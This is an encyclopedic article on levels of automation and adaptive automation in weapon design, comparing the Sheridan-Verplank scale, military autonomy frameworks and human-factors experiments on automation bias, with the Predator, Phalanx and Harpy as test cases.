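# Levels of automation and adaptive automation in weapon design

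## How people supervise weapons that act partly by themselves

Levels of automation are numbered steps on a scale that shows how a person and a machine divide a task. Engineers have used such scales since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published one with ten steps. Weapon designers, armed forces and treaty negotiators later adopted them. In adaptive automation, the system itself changes how much the machine does during the task, for example when the operator has too much to handle. Both ideas apply to weapons because a weapon can carry out part of an attack without a person, and someone has to decide which part.

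*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab invented the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War. By 2017, at least 89 countries owned such systems. All of them are meant to work under human supervision, but what the supervisor does varies a great deal.

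### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person operates a weapon through a computer. The person plans, instructs, monitors and sometimes intervenes, while the computer carries out the task from moment to moment. By contrast, a soldier who aims an anti-aircraft gun by hand moves the barrel and sees where the shells go.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence crews, traces the idea to Sheridan's interest in spaceflight. A signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer the craft in real time. Sheridan proposed dividing control between the people on the ground and the computers on board.

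Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps. The operator plans a task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the computer for errors, intervenes when the plan is finished or the computer needs help, and learns from the experience. On a ship with an automatic gun, the operator might plan by deciding which approaches need protection, then teach the computer by entering the speeds at which an object counts as a threat or the flight paths of friendly aircraft. The operator then watches the display and breaks off any engagement that looks wrong, and the crew uses what it learns to adjust the settings for the next watch.

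The cycle contains shorter loops. As Hawley and colleagues explain, monitoring feeds back into itself, because an odd reading prompts a closer look. Intervention usually leads back to teaching, because an operator who has interrupted the machine must give it a new goal. The slowest loop runs from learning back to planning. Sheridan's essay *Automation* adds diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This distinction matters for weapons because an operator who notices that something is wrong still needs time to work out what it is.

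### The engagement sequence

An attack also breaks down into steps: detect, identify, decide, release the weapon, assess the result. Air defence shows how each one works.

A radar detects a target by sending out radio signals and picking up the reflections. Most air defence computers rely on the target's path and speed to identify it. Missile defence systems often add an "identification, friend or foe" device, which sends a radio query to the approaching object. SIPRI points out that in practice the device can positively identify only friends. An object that fails to answer may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

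Deciding means choosing whether to attack and what to attack first. Close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome, which protects a larger area, calculates where each rocket is likely to land and whether it warrants an interceptor. After the weapon fires, a person or a machine checks whether the target is gone to determine whether to fire again.

A person or a machine can perform any of these steps. People also shape the attack before the sequence begins. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the engagement as part of a longer targeting cycle, in which armed forces choose objectives, draw up target lists, pick the means of attack, carry out the mission, and assess its effects. They use force during the mission, but may have decided to use it when they chose the objectives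 or drew up the lists. A commander who has set the area and the type of target has already decided much about the attack before any sensor switches on.

### Why armed forces automate

Speed is the oldest reason for letting weapons act partly by themselves. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, an undated training text on US Navy systems, a ship has less than a minute between first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. The time can be much shorter. On 30 January 2024, CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot down a missile launched from Houthi-held Yemen. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, reported for CNN that the ship used the Phalanx, its last-resort gun, and that the missile came within about a mile. At Mach 0.9, the speed the training text gives for subsonic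 missiles, a missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds.

Active protection systems on tanks and other vehicles have even less time, because they shoot down rockets and missiles a fraction of a second before impact. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, that distance falls to about 10 metres. Nobody can approve a shot that quickly, and all 17 designs in SIPRI's survey go from detection to firing without human input. The crew can still switch the system off.

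The need for speed explains automation in defensive guns far better than in weapons that circle over enemy territory for hours. For those weapons, the radio link is often the problem. Distance, terrain or enemy jamming can break it, and a weapon that needs a command for every action then stops being useful. One answer is *last mile targeting*, in which the machine handles the last stretch of the attack. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, discusses this approach for weapons that have only limited autonomy or lose contact with their operators. Designers can instead make a system shut down when it loses contact with its remote operator, as published details suggest Israel's Trophy protection system does on an uncrewed vehicle.

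Armed forces also want fewer operators per vehicle. When Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2005, the largest armed drones each needed several people, and military planners hoped that far fewer could control groups of drones. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with air traffic control, where one controller handles many aircraft because pilots on board do the flying. A drone operator can do the same only if each drone operates by itself for long stretches and not too many need help at once.

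### Workload, situation awareness and automation bias

Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to the operator's capacity. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an air warfare coordinator on a naval ship, who identifies unknown aircraft, keeps track of known ones, issues warnings and orders defensive launches. If too many of these tasks arrive at once, friendly aircraft may get their orders too late to stop an attack, or the coordinator may miss the moment to call off a weapon heading for an airliner. Too little work also causes trouble. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour.

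Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, lacked it on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly detected the aircraft and showed that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and already expecting an attack, misread this information and thought a combat aircraft was descending towards them.

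Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. For example, an analyst might approve a computer's suggested targets one after another without looking at the evidence behind them. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person can become a "passive approver". The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake and disregarded a machine that was right. Hawley and colleagues credit the US Army's Patriot missile system, in its automatic mode, with successful interceptions of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, but they also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks. Supervisors therefore need a way to tell when to trust the machine, and general advice to trust it more or less does not give them one.

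### Automation and autonomy

Engineers use "automation" broadly. Sheridan's definition, which Hawley and colleagues quote, covers any mechanical or electrical device that replaces human "observation, decision, or effort", so it applies to both cruise control and a missile battery.

"Autonomy" is harder to define than "automation". Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, draws on a US Defense Department planning document to distinguish them. An automatic system repeats a fully programmed routine, while an autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that a person has set. The two differ in their freedom of action, which a machine can have to varying degrees.

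Missile engineers may call a missile autonomous when it finds its target by itself, even if a person chose that target before launch. In policy debates, an autonomous weapon system commonly means one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though official definitions differ. This meaning depends on what people do after activation more than on how sophisticated the machine is, so some writers include landmines.

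### Three weapons

Three weapons make useful test cases for any description of shared control, because people act at quite different moments in each.

A crew on the ground controls a remotely piloted armed drone, such as the American MQ-1 Predator, over a radio link and watches the pictures from its sensors. Software may hold the aircraft on its course, but the crew judges whether the object on the screen is the intended target, decides whether to attack, and must give a command to release each missile. Afterwards, the crew uses the sensors to check the result.

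The Phalanx, which defended the Gravely, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980. According to the Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), once a commander activates the automatic mode, the gun searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks targets, fires at them and assesses the kill, all by itself. Its computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. An operator supervises throughout and can break off the engagement.

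The same gun has a manual mode, in which the computer identifies a threat and displays "recommend fire", and the operator then fires. The newer Block 1B version also has control stations where operators can visually track and identify targets before engaging them, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX. The test case here is only the automatic mode.

The third weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. It is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. It attacks radars by homing in on their signals. Before launch, people choose the area and the radio frequencies that count as a target. The Harpy then flies to the area along a programmed route or by satellite navigation and switches on its seeker. Watts and Bode (2023) write in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*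 that if the Harpy picks up a matching signal, it can home in on the source and destroy it without immediate supervision by an operator. Saxon concludes that the last human decision is the one to launch. Most loitering munitions work under remote control instead, and some newer members of the Harpy family have a mode that lets an operator call off the attack until seconds before impact.

The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has given conflicting accounts of how much the weapon does by itself. In 2015 the company told Saxon by email that a person always takes part in acquiring the target. Its publicity described a weapon that detected and attacked radars autonomously, and IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a sales brochure, still calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". The publicity fits the other accounts of how the Harpy works. Watts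 and Bode caution that public sources leave it unclear what rules a particular air force imposes on its crews.

A weapon can attack long after its crew launches it. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Watts and Bode, using more recent figures from the manufacturer, give the Harpy's endurance as nine hours. IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy without intelligence on the target's location. Crews may therefore launch it before the target radar has begun to transmit.

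## The ten-level scale and its military versions

People do different jobs at different moments when operating the Predator, the Phalanx and the Harpy, and a numbered scale is the usual shorthand for such differences. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The report reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Sheridan and Verplank had in mind jobs such as searching, recovering objects and handling equipment.

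In the 1970s, divers were reaching the greatest depths at which they could work. Remotely controlled arms could go deeper, but they were clumsy and their cameras showed little in cloudy water. Nobody could yet build a robot that did such work without an operator. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits of a fully autonomous machine without having to build one. A designer could give part of a decision to the computer and leave the rest to the operator.

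Sheridan and Verplank meant their scale for small decisions, and the title of their table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". SUPERMAN, a system T. L. Brooks was then developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked in small steps of this kind, each with a clear end. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If it met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, turned back and tried again.

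### The ten levels

Suppose the arm has to grip an object on the seabed. At level 1, the operator works out the possible grips, picks one and starts the movement, which the machine carries out. At level 2, the computer lists the possible grips. At level 3, it also suggests one, but the operator can use another. At level 4, the computer picks the grip, and the operator either starts the movement or refuses.

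At level 5, the computer starts the movement itself once the operator approves. At level 6, it tells the operator which grip it has picked, allows plenty of time for an objection, and goes ahead if none comes. From level 7 upwards, the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides the operator should know. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job.

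| Level | Who finds the options | Who chooses | Who starts the action | What the computer tells the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person | Nothing specified |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person | The options |
| 3 | Computer | Person, who may ignore a suggestion | Person | The options and a suggestion |
| 4 | Computer | Computer, but the person may refuse | Person | Its choice |
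| 5 | Computer | Computer, if the person approves | Computer | Its choice, before acting |
| 6 | Computer | Computer, unless the person objects | Computer | Its choice, in time to stop it |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if asked |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if it decides to |
| 10 | Computer | Computer, including whether to act | Computer | What it did, if it decides to |

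The columns change at different points on the scale. Between levels 1 and 2, the computer takes over finding the options. Between levels 3 and 4 it takes over the choice, and between levels 4 and 5 it takes over starting the action. At level 6, the computer acts unless the operator objects. From level 7 to level 9, only the reporting changes. A gun at level 7 and a gun at level 9 would fire at the same targets without approval, but their crews would learn different amounts afterwards. Fuller reporting could help a crew correct the next engagement, but it does not affect who starts the current one. By contrast, in the three steps from level 4 to level 7, the operator goes from firing the gun personally to being told that it has fired.

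Johnson and colleagues find six kinds of behaviour in the original table: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and informing the other party about it. Getting, selecting and starting are parts of the task itself, while requesting, approving and informing are communication between the person and the computer. A higher level can therefore mean that the computer does more of the task, needs less permission or informs people less.

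The wording has also changed. The original 1978 table ran to three pages, and most writers reproduce a condensed list. In that list, the computer offers no assistance at level 1, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) prints the condensed list but describes the computer as taking over once the person has decided at the lowest levels of the 1978 scale. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, gives a revised wording in which a machine performs the actual operation even at level 1. At level 3, the computer suggests one action in the 1978 table but narrows the choice to a few in the condensed list.

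The change at level 6 matters most for weapons. In the 1978 scale, the computer informs the operator in plenty of time to stop the action, while in the condensed list the operator has "a restricted time to veto". A gun that gives its operator two seconds to object meets the later description but hardly the earlier one. A later section covers approval and veto in detail.

### The three weapons on the scale

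The Predator looks like the easiest of the three weapons to place, though its level may depend on which wording of the scale is used. Under the 1978 wording, its crew's decision to fire belongs at level 1, because the machine acts only after a person has decided everything. Under the condensed wording, level 1 is doubtful, because software assists the crew by holding the aircraft on course.

The Predator's level also depends on which decision the analyst looks at. During a single flight, it can be near the bottom of the scale for its weapons and near the top for its steering. The software that holds the course makes many small corrections without approval, which puts steering at level 7 or above. If a designer added software that marked possible targets on the video, the decision to fire would move to level 2, or to level 3 if the software recommended one of them. The crew would still give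 the command.

The Phalanx in automatic mode fires without waiting for approval, so it is above level 5. Its operator can break off an engagement, as at level 6, but that level also requires the computer to announce its choice before acting and leave "plenty of time" for an objection. Level 7 is a better description if the operator learns of an engagement only as the gun opens fire. In many attacks, the operator is unlikely to have plenty of time because a missile must be shot down so soon after it is detected, though there may be longer with a slow aircraft that the radar picked up far away.

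Stopping an engagement also differs from vetoing it, because a veto comes before the first round is fired and an order to stop may come after several hundred. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 6 implies a need for a stop function, yet the original table contains none. Halting a burst halfway through is an important form of control, but the scale has no level for it.

The level of the gun's manual mode, in which the operator fires on the computer's recommendation, depends on how one interprets the button press. The mode is level 4 if pressing the button counts as starting the action, and level 5 if it counts as approving an action that the computer then starts.

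The Harpy could go at either end of the scale, depending on which decision is rated. People decide to launch it, which is level 1, but the weapon alone decides to dive at a particular radar, possibly hours later, which is level 7 or higher. The condensed description of level 10, in which the computer acts autonomously and ignores the human, seems to fit the dive. The 1978 description fits less well, because the crew had already decided, by launching the Harpy, that radars in that area should be attacked.

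The reporting levels do not suit the Harpy either. Levels 8 and 9 describe a computer that can report but waits to be asked or withholds the information. The Harpy has no link to its crew after launch and so cannot report at all, a case the scale does not cover. Newer members of the Harpy family that let an operator call off the attack come closer to level 6, although this veto is of little use to an operator who cannot see what the weapon has chosen.

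Some weapons also change level while in use. Hawley and colleagues describe a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage ballistic missiles. Sheridan calls this trading control, where the person hands the task over to the computer, as distinct from sharing control, where the two handle different parts of the task at the same time. The switch doesn't change the battery's radar or missiles, so a level describes a weapon in a particular mode. Anyone who assigns a level to a weapon should name the mode, the decision and the version of the scale.

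### The US Air Force's autonomous control levels

The armed forces that bought drones wanted to know how capable an aircraft was, which the 1978 scale did not measure. In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory described a different scale, the autonomous control levels. He was interested in how a drone responds when events do not go to plan.

The chart runs from level 0, a remotely piloted vehicle, to level 10, a fully autonomous one. A drone at level 1 flies a mission that people planned in advance, and at level 2 the mission can change. At level 3 the drone compensates for faults and unexpected events, and at level 4 it responds to them by changing its own route. At level 5 several vehicles coordinate their movements, and at level 6 they cooperate on a shared goal. Above level 6, the vehicles need a growing understanding of the battlefield, and at level 9 they act as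 a swarm.

*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of underwater and aerial vehicles, puts the top of the chart at level 9 instead of 10, but it clearly explains that each level adds a set of functions to the one below. The levels therefore measure what the machine can do. A drone that learns to land safely after an engine fault moves up the chart, even if its crew still approves every shot.

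The Harpy shows how far this chart can diverge from the 1978 scale. As the manufacturer describes it, the weapon does not need to cooperate with other aircraft or understand the battlefield, so it belongs near the bottom of Clough's chart. Its final choice of target, however, belongs near the top of the 1978 scale. Both placings are reasonable, because a transmitting radar is easy to find and the Harpy therefore needs little sophistication to attack one without approval.

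A group of drones that could share out search areas, avoid each other in flight and cover for a damaged member would be around level 6 on Clough's chart, even if its operators still chose every target and released every weapon. Someone who read only the chart might think such a group is a bigger step towards machines that kill without approval than the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries already sells.

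### ALFUS and its three axes

By the early 2000s, the Air Force laboratory and the Army Science Board each had their own set of levels. An informal working group of US government agencies tried to agree on common terms. Huang, Messina and colleagues explain in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that no commonly accepted measures of a robot's autonomy existed, and that any useful measure had to cover many dimensions and serve many audiences.

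*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the models for ALFUS, which uses three axes. Mission complexity covers how difficult the task is, including how many subtasks it has and how much coordination they need. Environmental complexity covers conditions such as rough ground, moving obstacles or radio interference. Human independence covers how little help the machine needs, which an evaluator can judge partly from how often and for how long an operator has to step in.

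NIST, the US standards institute that published ALFUS, calls what the model describes "contextual autonomous capability" because ALFUS rates a robot for a particular mission in a particular environment. A ground robot that crosses an empty car park by itself may need constant help in a forest, even with the same software. The 1978 scale has no axis for mission or environment, and an operator's power to approve or refuse is the same in both places.

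A higher score on the human independence axis means less human involvement, while a higher score on the other two axes means the machine can handle a harder job. Reporting all three scores preserves this distinction, but combining them into a single number can produce odd results.

Averaging a robot's scores for mission, environment and independence, each from 0 to 10, can hide how independent it is. An imaginary bomb-disposal robot does difficult work in a damaged building under close control, and scores 8 for its mission, 6 for its environment and 1 for independence. An imaginary patrol robot circles a fenced yard without help, and scores 2, 3 and 10. With equal weights, both average 5, so a commander could not tell from the average which one could operate without an operator.

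The independence axis also leaves out whether a weapon needs permission to act. A drone that rarely needs help may still have to wait for approval before it fires. Giving that approval might take the operator four seconds in a two-hour flight, which would barely affect a measure of how long people were involved, yet it could be the only human decision to attack that particular target. Another operator might spend the whole flight correcting a drone's course and have no say in what it attacks.

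### NATO and operators with several vehicles

When one operator controls several vehicles, a single automation level for each machine becomes even less informative, because the operator's attention moves between vehicles and tasks, and the computer may be free to act on its own in some tasks but not in others. NATO's study group on uncrewed vehicles considered levels of automation as part of this problem. It treated a level as a convenient label for a range of fairly similar working relationships between people and automation. As computers gain new abilities, the number of possible relationships grows, and any list of levels groups them only roughly.

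Moving up a level in such a framework changes who does what and who needs whose agreement. It doesn't necessarily make the machine more skilled. For example, an operator might let the computer handle route changes during the quiet part of a mission and take them back near a border, using the same aircraft and software.

*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, from a US project, describes a prototype control station for several drones in which four of the operator's tasks each have several levels of automation. The tasks are allocation (deciding which drone gets which job), route planning, analysing images, and controlling weapons. An operator could let the computer plan every route while keeping the weapons under manual control. With four levels for each task, such a station would have 256 possible combinations of settings, which one overall level could not distinguish.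 Separate levels for each task would at least show how far weapons control is automated, which is the setting that matters most to the people under the drones. The next section covers separate levels for the stages of a single task.

An industry group that advises NATO used a much shorter scale for individual drones. Its four levels are a remotely controlled system, an automated system with fixed responses, an autonomous system that pursues goals under fixed rules, and an autonomous system that can learn and change some of its own rules. The levels describe where the machine's behaviour comes from, which is closer to its skill than to what it is permitted to do. The Phalanx would be at the second level because its computer applies fixed tests, but it can still fire without approval.

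Later work for NATO moved away from rating whole machines. *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, covers law, ethics and engineering, and grew out of a 2013–14 programme involving 19 countries, NATO and the European Union. It describes autonomy as a capability of a system that operates within a larger arrangement of organisations, policies, guidance and human control. In one chapter, Theunissen and Suarez argue that high levels are not necessarily desirable for many tasks, and that the best designs often combine human and machine control. A military buyer who treats the top of a scale as the goal may therefore pay for automation that makes the system worse.

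### Levels for drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, jamming has given drone makers a reason to automate one function at a time. A small attack drone often loses its radio link as it nears the target, perhaps only a few hundred metres away. With last-mile targeting, the pilot marks a target on the video, and software steers the drone towards it even if the pilot then loses the video.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance equipment for such drones, has described a development plan with five levels. The first is this guidance over the last stretch, the second is automatic bombing, the third is finding and attacking targets, the fourth is navigation, and the fifth is take-off and landing. Because the levels are numbered according to a product plan, they are a poor guide to how much control a human has.

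Most steps on this scale add a machine skill. At level 1, a person has still picked the target. The important change in permission comes at level 3, if the drone is allowed to attack what it finds without a person's approval. Levels 4 and 5 add useful flying skills but don't further reduce people's role in choosing the target. A pilot could still choose the target for a drone that navigates, takes off and lands automatically, so a manufacturer could build the functions of levels 4 and 5 without the most contentious part of level 3.

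The ladder also separates starting an attack from being able to stop it, a distinction the 1978 scale does not make. With last-mile targeting, the operator chooses the target and starts the attack, which is level 1 in the 1978 wording. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer stop the drone if a civilian walks into its path. The level stays the same because Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how an action starts and cover little of what happens during it.

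### One drone, three upgrades

The War on the Rocks article *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* separates three things that people call autonomy: the command relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision the machine automates. Each can change without the others.

At first, the drone flies a route that its crew planned before take-off. Its software detects vehicles in the video, ranks them as possible targets and suggests one. The crew may ignore the suggestion, and a crew member gives every command to fire. The decision to fire is at level 3 on the 1978 scale. The aircraft is at level 1 of Clough's autonomous control levels, because it can carry out a planned mission but cannot adapt it.

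The first upgrade gives the drone software that diagnoses faults and plans a new route around bad weather or a newly detected missile battery. The drone is now at about level 4 on Clough's chart. The crew chooses targets and fires as before, so the decision to fire stays at level 3 on the 1978 scale. The drone probably also scores higher for human independence in ALFUS, because the crew corrects its route less often.

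Next, the manufacturer gives the same drone better sensors, which let it work in a city where jamming is common, but leaves the rule about firing unchanged. The drone's ALFUS score for environmental complexity rises, but its score for independence could fall because the crew may have to check more doubtful images in a crowded street.

The third upgrade changes one setting, which might take a programmer an afternoon. The software ranks vehicles as accurately as before, but it now announces its first choice and fires after 20 seconds unless the crew objects. On the 1978 scale, the decision to fire moves from level 3 to level 6, provided that 20 seconds counts as plenty of time. The drone has gained no flying or recognition skill, so a rating based on skill gives no reason to move it up Clough's chart. Only this upgrade lets the drone begin an attack that no crew member has approved.

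## Separate levels for sensing, analysis, decision and action

A scale that rates only the decision could put a crew that picks its targets from raw video at the same level as a crew that picks them from a map after software has removed everything it takes for civilian traffic. Both crews choose every target and give every command to fire. But the second crew will never consider a vehicle that the software has wrongly removed, and it may attack a civilian vehicle that the software failed to remove.

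*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation. Sheridan had co-written the ten-level scale in 1978.

Information acquisition means gathering data and sorting it. At a low level of automation, a machine only moves a sensor to scan the sky. At a higher level it highlights some of the objects it detects, and at an even higher level it hides those it classifies as unimportant. Information analysis means drawing conclusions from the data, such as predicting where an aircraft will be in a minute or combining several readings into one assessment. Decision selection means choosing what to do, and here Parasuraman and colleagues kept the ten levels. Action implementation means carrying out that choice. They give the everyday example of a photocopier, which automates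 more of the action if it also sorts and staples the pages.

The functions closely match the steps of an engagement. Detecting is information acquisition, identifying is information analysis, and releasing the weapon is action implementation. Assessing the result starts information acquisition and analysis again.

A system therefore has a profile of four levels. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, profile THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. They rate its automation relatively high for acquisition, analysis and decision selection but low for action implementation, because a person controls whether the chosen action goes ahead.

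### Choosing a level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation first by their effect on the operator. A designer picks a provisional level for each function and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skills, and whether the operator would stop checking the machine. If the effects are bad, the designer changes the level and evaluates it again. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would cause, and may have to repeat the process several times.

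Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise that information acquisition and analysis can be automated to a very high level if the automation is reliable. When a decision could kill or endanger people, they recommend at most a moderate level of decision automation, with the operator making the final decision, unless designers can guarantee perfect reliability, which they say is rarely possible. THAAD automates decision selection to a high level, so it does not obviously follow this advice, although a person still has to let the action proceed.

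The 2000 model makes an exception for emergencies when nobody could respond in time. For example, a nuclear reactor that detects a serious fault lowers its control rods without waiting for an operator's approval. The same reasoning applies to the Phalanx in automatic mode, but not to the Harpy, which can search for hours.

### Profiles of the three weapons

The table gives rough profiles for the attack itself, with THAAD for comparison. "Low" under action implementation means a person starts the action, as in the published THAAD profile, even if the missile then steers itself.

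| Weapon | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Moderate | Low | Low | Low |
| Phalanx, manual mode | High | High | Moderate | Low |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | High | High | High | High |
| Harpy, after launch | High | High | High | High |
| THAAD | High | High | High | Low |

The Predator's sensors collect the pictures, but the crew aims the sensors and interprets the pictures. Software that marks possible targets raises the decision to fire to level 2 on the ten-level scale. In the profile, this software appears under information analysis, because the crew's idea of what is on the ground now comes partly from a computer.

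On the ten-level scale, the Phalanx is at level 4 or 5 in manual mode and about level 7 in automatic mode, yet acquisition and analysis are automated to the same degree in both. In manual mode the operator presses the button, but the same radar and computer produce the "recommend fire" message. If the radar measures an object's speed incorrectly, the operator gets a bad recommendation and may have nothing to compare it with. The control stations on the newer Block 1B version give the operator a second source of information by letting them look at the object. A single level for the decision to fire would not show that improvement.

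After launch, the Harpy performs all four functions by itself. Its level of automation for analysis is "high" because no person checks the result, even though the analysis is simple and only matches radar signals against set frequencies.

The Phalanx in automatic mode has the same profile as the original Harpy, although its operator can break off an engagement and the Harpy's crew cannot. The four levels describe who performs each function, but not how long ago a person last had input or whether anyone can stop the attack.

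### Experiments with imperfect aids

The advice to automate analysis more freely than decisions rests on experiments in which a computer sometimes gave people wrong information. In an early one, by Crocoll and Coury (1990), people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. The computer gave some people status information about the aircraft and others a recommended identification. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information, which people still had to interpret for themselves.

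Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a more realistic task with 18 participants. A map showed enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it, while also handling a communications task. The experiment compared four kinds of aid:

- An information aid listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with details such as the distances between them, and left the choice to the participant.
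- A low-level decision aid put all the pairings in order of priority.
- A medium-level decision aid showed only the best three.
- A high-level decision aid showed only the best one.

The aids were right either 80 per cent or 60 per cent of the time. When an aid was right, participants chose more accurately. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the one that gave the single best choice helped most. Reliable decision aids also made people faster, which is a large part of why they appeal to armed forces.

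When the more reliable aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. The drop was smaller with the aids that were right only 60 per cent of the time, presumably because people had learned to doubt them. But Rovira and colleagues found that at this lower reliability, errors in the information aid also led to worse decisions. The advantage of information over recommendations was clearest when the automation was reliable enough for people to trust it.

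Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude from this that decision automation in combat should stay at a moderate level. The experiment supports a stricter conclusion, because even a full list in order of priority, which is a modest form of help, caused a sharp drop in accuracy when the advice was wrong. Participants did better with wrong advice only when the computer left out the ranking.

In another battlefield task, wrong advice again did more harm when it came as a decision than when it came as information, in both 10-minute and 30-minute sessions. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed the state of the ice, and nine had a display that gave instructions. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the instructions did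 more harm than the status display.

### Counting the errors

Recommendations can be a better choice than status information even if they lead to a bigger loss when the aid is wrong, because a good aid is seldom wrong. In an invented example, an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 engagements. With recommendations, a crew decides correctly in 98 per cent of the cases where the aid is right and 40 per cent of those where it is wrong, for a total of 951 correct decisions. With status information, the crew decides correctly in 90 per cent and 80 per cent of those cases respectively, for a total of 895.

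The crew makes fewer errors in total with recommendations. But it makes 30 bad decisions after bad advice, compared with 10 in the same cases when it has only status information. If these are attacks on friendly aircraft and all the other errors are missed shots at enemy ones, the recommendations do more harm overall once an attack on a friendly aircraft counts for more than about four missed shots. Most air forces would surely accept that weighting.

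With the same percentages, recommendations do worse even on the total number of correct decisions if the aid is right less than about 83 per cent of the time. The real threshold is hard to predict, because people check a reliable aid less than an unreliable one. Improving an aid from 90 to 95 per cent reliability halves the wrong recommendations, but the crew may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

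### Routine gains and losses on failure

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments to see whether this trade-off holds more widely. They ranked the systems in each experiment by "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more within a function or takes on later functions. They then used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with how well people performed. Tau is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

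| What the experiments measured | Number of studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls. The results for workload and situation awareness were weaker and more mixed, and in two studies people reported a higher workload with more automation. The analysis did not support the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, since each increase seemed to bring both more benefit and more risk.

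Six studies that compared automation of analysis with automation of decisions produced the most important result for the four-function model. Across these studies, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the danger rises most when a machine starts to select actions, perhaps because people who make their own choices stay more aware of the situation.

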